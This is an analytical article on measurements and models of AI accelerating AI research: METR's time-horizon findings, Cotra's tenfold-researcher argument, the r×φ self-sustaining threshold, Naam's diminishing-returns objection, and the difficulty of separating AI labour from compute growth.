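METR found a similar gap in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models can complete checkable tasks that take people up to 27 hours. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, although the newest models had gone from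 "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real work from employees than on METR's original tasks.

An experiment at Anthropic shows how much a clear score helps AI agents. In April 2026, the company gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The problem was also set in advance in TasteVal, where the newest model chose small experiments better than experts did.

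Models' judgement also seems to be improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had made a mistake, and asked models what they would have done next. Another model, which could see how each session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated the suggestion better in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. Models would do less well against researchers who had not just made a mistake, but the 13-point rise in five months is still informative because every model was tested on the same moments.

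### Cotra's tenfold researchers

The day after METR published its assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, drew a much more alarming conclusion from it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If the growth of compute hasn't changed, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
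2. Software progress needs both labour and chips for experiments. If the two are equally important and σ is 1, labour has to increase by the square of the software speedup, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary increase is larger still, perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. The answer changes greatly across METR's range, so the agreement is weaker than it looks. The table repeats the first two steps for other overall speedups, on the assumption that software used to contribute between half and two-thirds of progress.

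| Overall speedup | Software speedup needed | Increase in labour needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2 to 3 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times | About 3 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

Cotra compares a tenfold gain to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes for everyone else, rather than to a team of ten. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring more people, however many.

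Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Between October 2025 and October 2026, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If, for example, every further two years' worth doubled the pace again, the next two years' worth would take 6 months, the following two would take 3 months, and the two after that would take 6 weeks. The whole infinite series would take 12 months. Yudkowsky's 1996 series has the same form, but with chip speed instead of AI progress.

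If each two years' worth of progress added the same amount to the pace instead of doubling it, so that Anthropic went from 2 times the old rate to 3, then 4, the company would make a little over three years' worth of progress in the next year. One doubling fits both patterns equally well, so the past year's figures don't show which, if either, is right.

The extrapolation also assumes that gains on well-specified tasks carry over to the rest of research and that chips don't run short. O’Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, objects that engineers who write and debug code several times faster still need time on a cluster to test their ideas, so hardware becomes the constraint. Cotra's second step partly allows for this, which is why a tenfold gain in labour yields much less than tenfold progress. But if σ is below 1, each further gain in labour achieves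 less than Cotra's formula predicts.

METR's central estimate, that software began to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, is some evidence against a very low σ. If σ were 0.5 and the weights were equal, unlimited labour could only double research effort, which would hardly allow so large a speedup. But the low end of METR's range is a speedup of only about 1.5 times, which is possible even under that limit.

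### When acceleration sustains itself

AI can double the pace of research without starting an explosion. If Anthropic gave its researchers a better tool and then stopped improving it, they would work faster but wouldn't keep getting faster. In July 2026, Cunningham and colleagues modelled in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether the feedback from AI to AI research could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration.

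After full automation, the condition is the familiar one that r must be above 1. While people still do part of the work, doubling the quality of AI software doesn't necessarily double the amount of useful research labour, so the condition needs another factor:

r × φ > 1

Here φ (phi) is the number of times research labour doubles when AI software doubles once, and r is the value for a fixed number of chips. If r is 0.9, as in one estimate, φ has to be above 1.1.

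The reports from Anthropic staff allow a very rough guess at φ. Staff put the gain from AI at about 4 times in March 2026 and about 12 times in the autumn, an increase of 1.6 doublings in seven months. If software used to triple every year and has been improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast, it doubled between 2.3 and 2.8 times over the same months. Dividing 1.6 by those figures gives a φ of about 0.6 or 0.7, which makes r × φ a little over half the value required for a self-sustaining loop.

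Neither staff figure is reliable, and part of the gain came from larger training runs, so the value for software alone is probably lower. But φ could rise as the last human tasks disappear. In Davidson's simple formula, going from 98% to 99% automation at least doubles the amount of research done, just as going from 80% to 90% does. A loop that is too weak to cross the threshold today could therefore cross it shortly before full automation.

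### Naam on diminishing returns

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, thinks the loop is much further from the threshold. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In terms of Yudkowsky's reactor, that corresponds to a k of 0.1 to 0.2. An improvement of 10 points would lead to another 1 or 2 points, then a few tenths of a point more, and the total would level off somewhere between about 11 and 12.5.

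He argues that impressive AI scores bring sharply diminishing returns in real research, and that labs need exponentially more resources just to maintain the present pace. Better AI may therefore be necessary merely to prevent a slowdown. The chip industry, for example, needed eighteen times as much research effort to keep Moore's law steady. If automated researchers supply that kind of extra effort in AI, they could do an enormous amount of work without speeding up progress.

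In his September essay, Naam wrote that he saw no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment has since weakened that point. Mowshowitz notes that anyone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had barely changed apart from a single jump, but not once the internal models are included. Even so, AI could make a company twice as fast while Naam's loop remained too weak to sustain itself. The models that helped Anthropic's researchers also improved because the company trained them on more chips, and the growth in chips doesn't depend on the loop.

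Naam's estimate has the same weakness as the more optimistic ones, because it extends current data to a kind of research that nobody has observed. He intends his conclusion to apply to fully autonomous AI research, but the result there depends on r, and published estimates of r range from well below 1 to well above it. Naam says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, that he may be the next to do so, and that the field needs better data. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, is agnostic about whether an explosion will happen. He doubts that the answer matters much, because he expects AI to become superhuman at most things even without one.

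### Everything grew at once

None of these measurements shows what would happen if the amount of thinking increased but computing power did not. Companies hired more researchers in 2026, bought more chips, and used some of those chips to run more and better AI agents. If a company's progress doubled, the agents may have caused most of the increase, but the company could also run more experiments every month.

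METR's finding about training compute rules out only one explanation, that training compute began growing faster. Training compute still grew, and the finding doesn't cover experimental compute, which a lab can increase by reassigning chips. Anthropic's September measurements include how it allocates its computing power, but no one can tell from one company's breakdown how fast its research would have gone with the same agents and half the experiments.

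Growth in AI labour is tied to growth in chips because every agent runs on them, so an outsider who sees only the total can't tell which change mattered. The randomised trial that Cunningham and colleagues proposed would separate the two, but no company has published such a trial.
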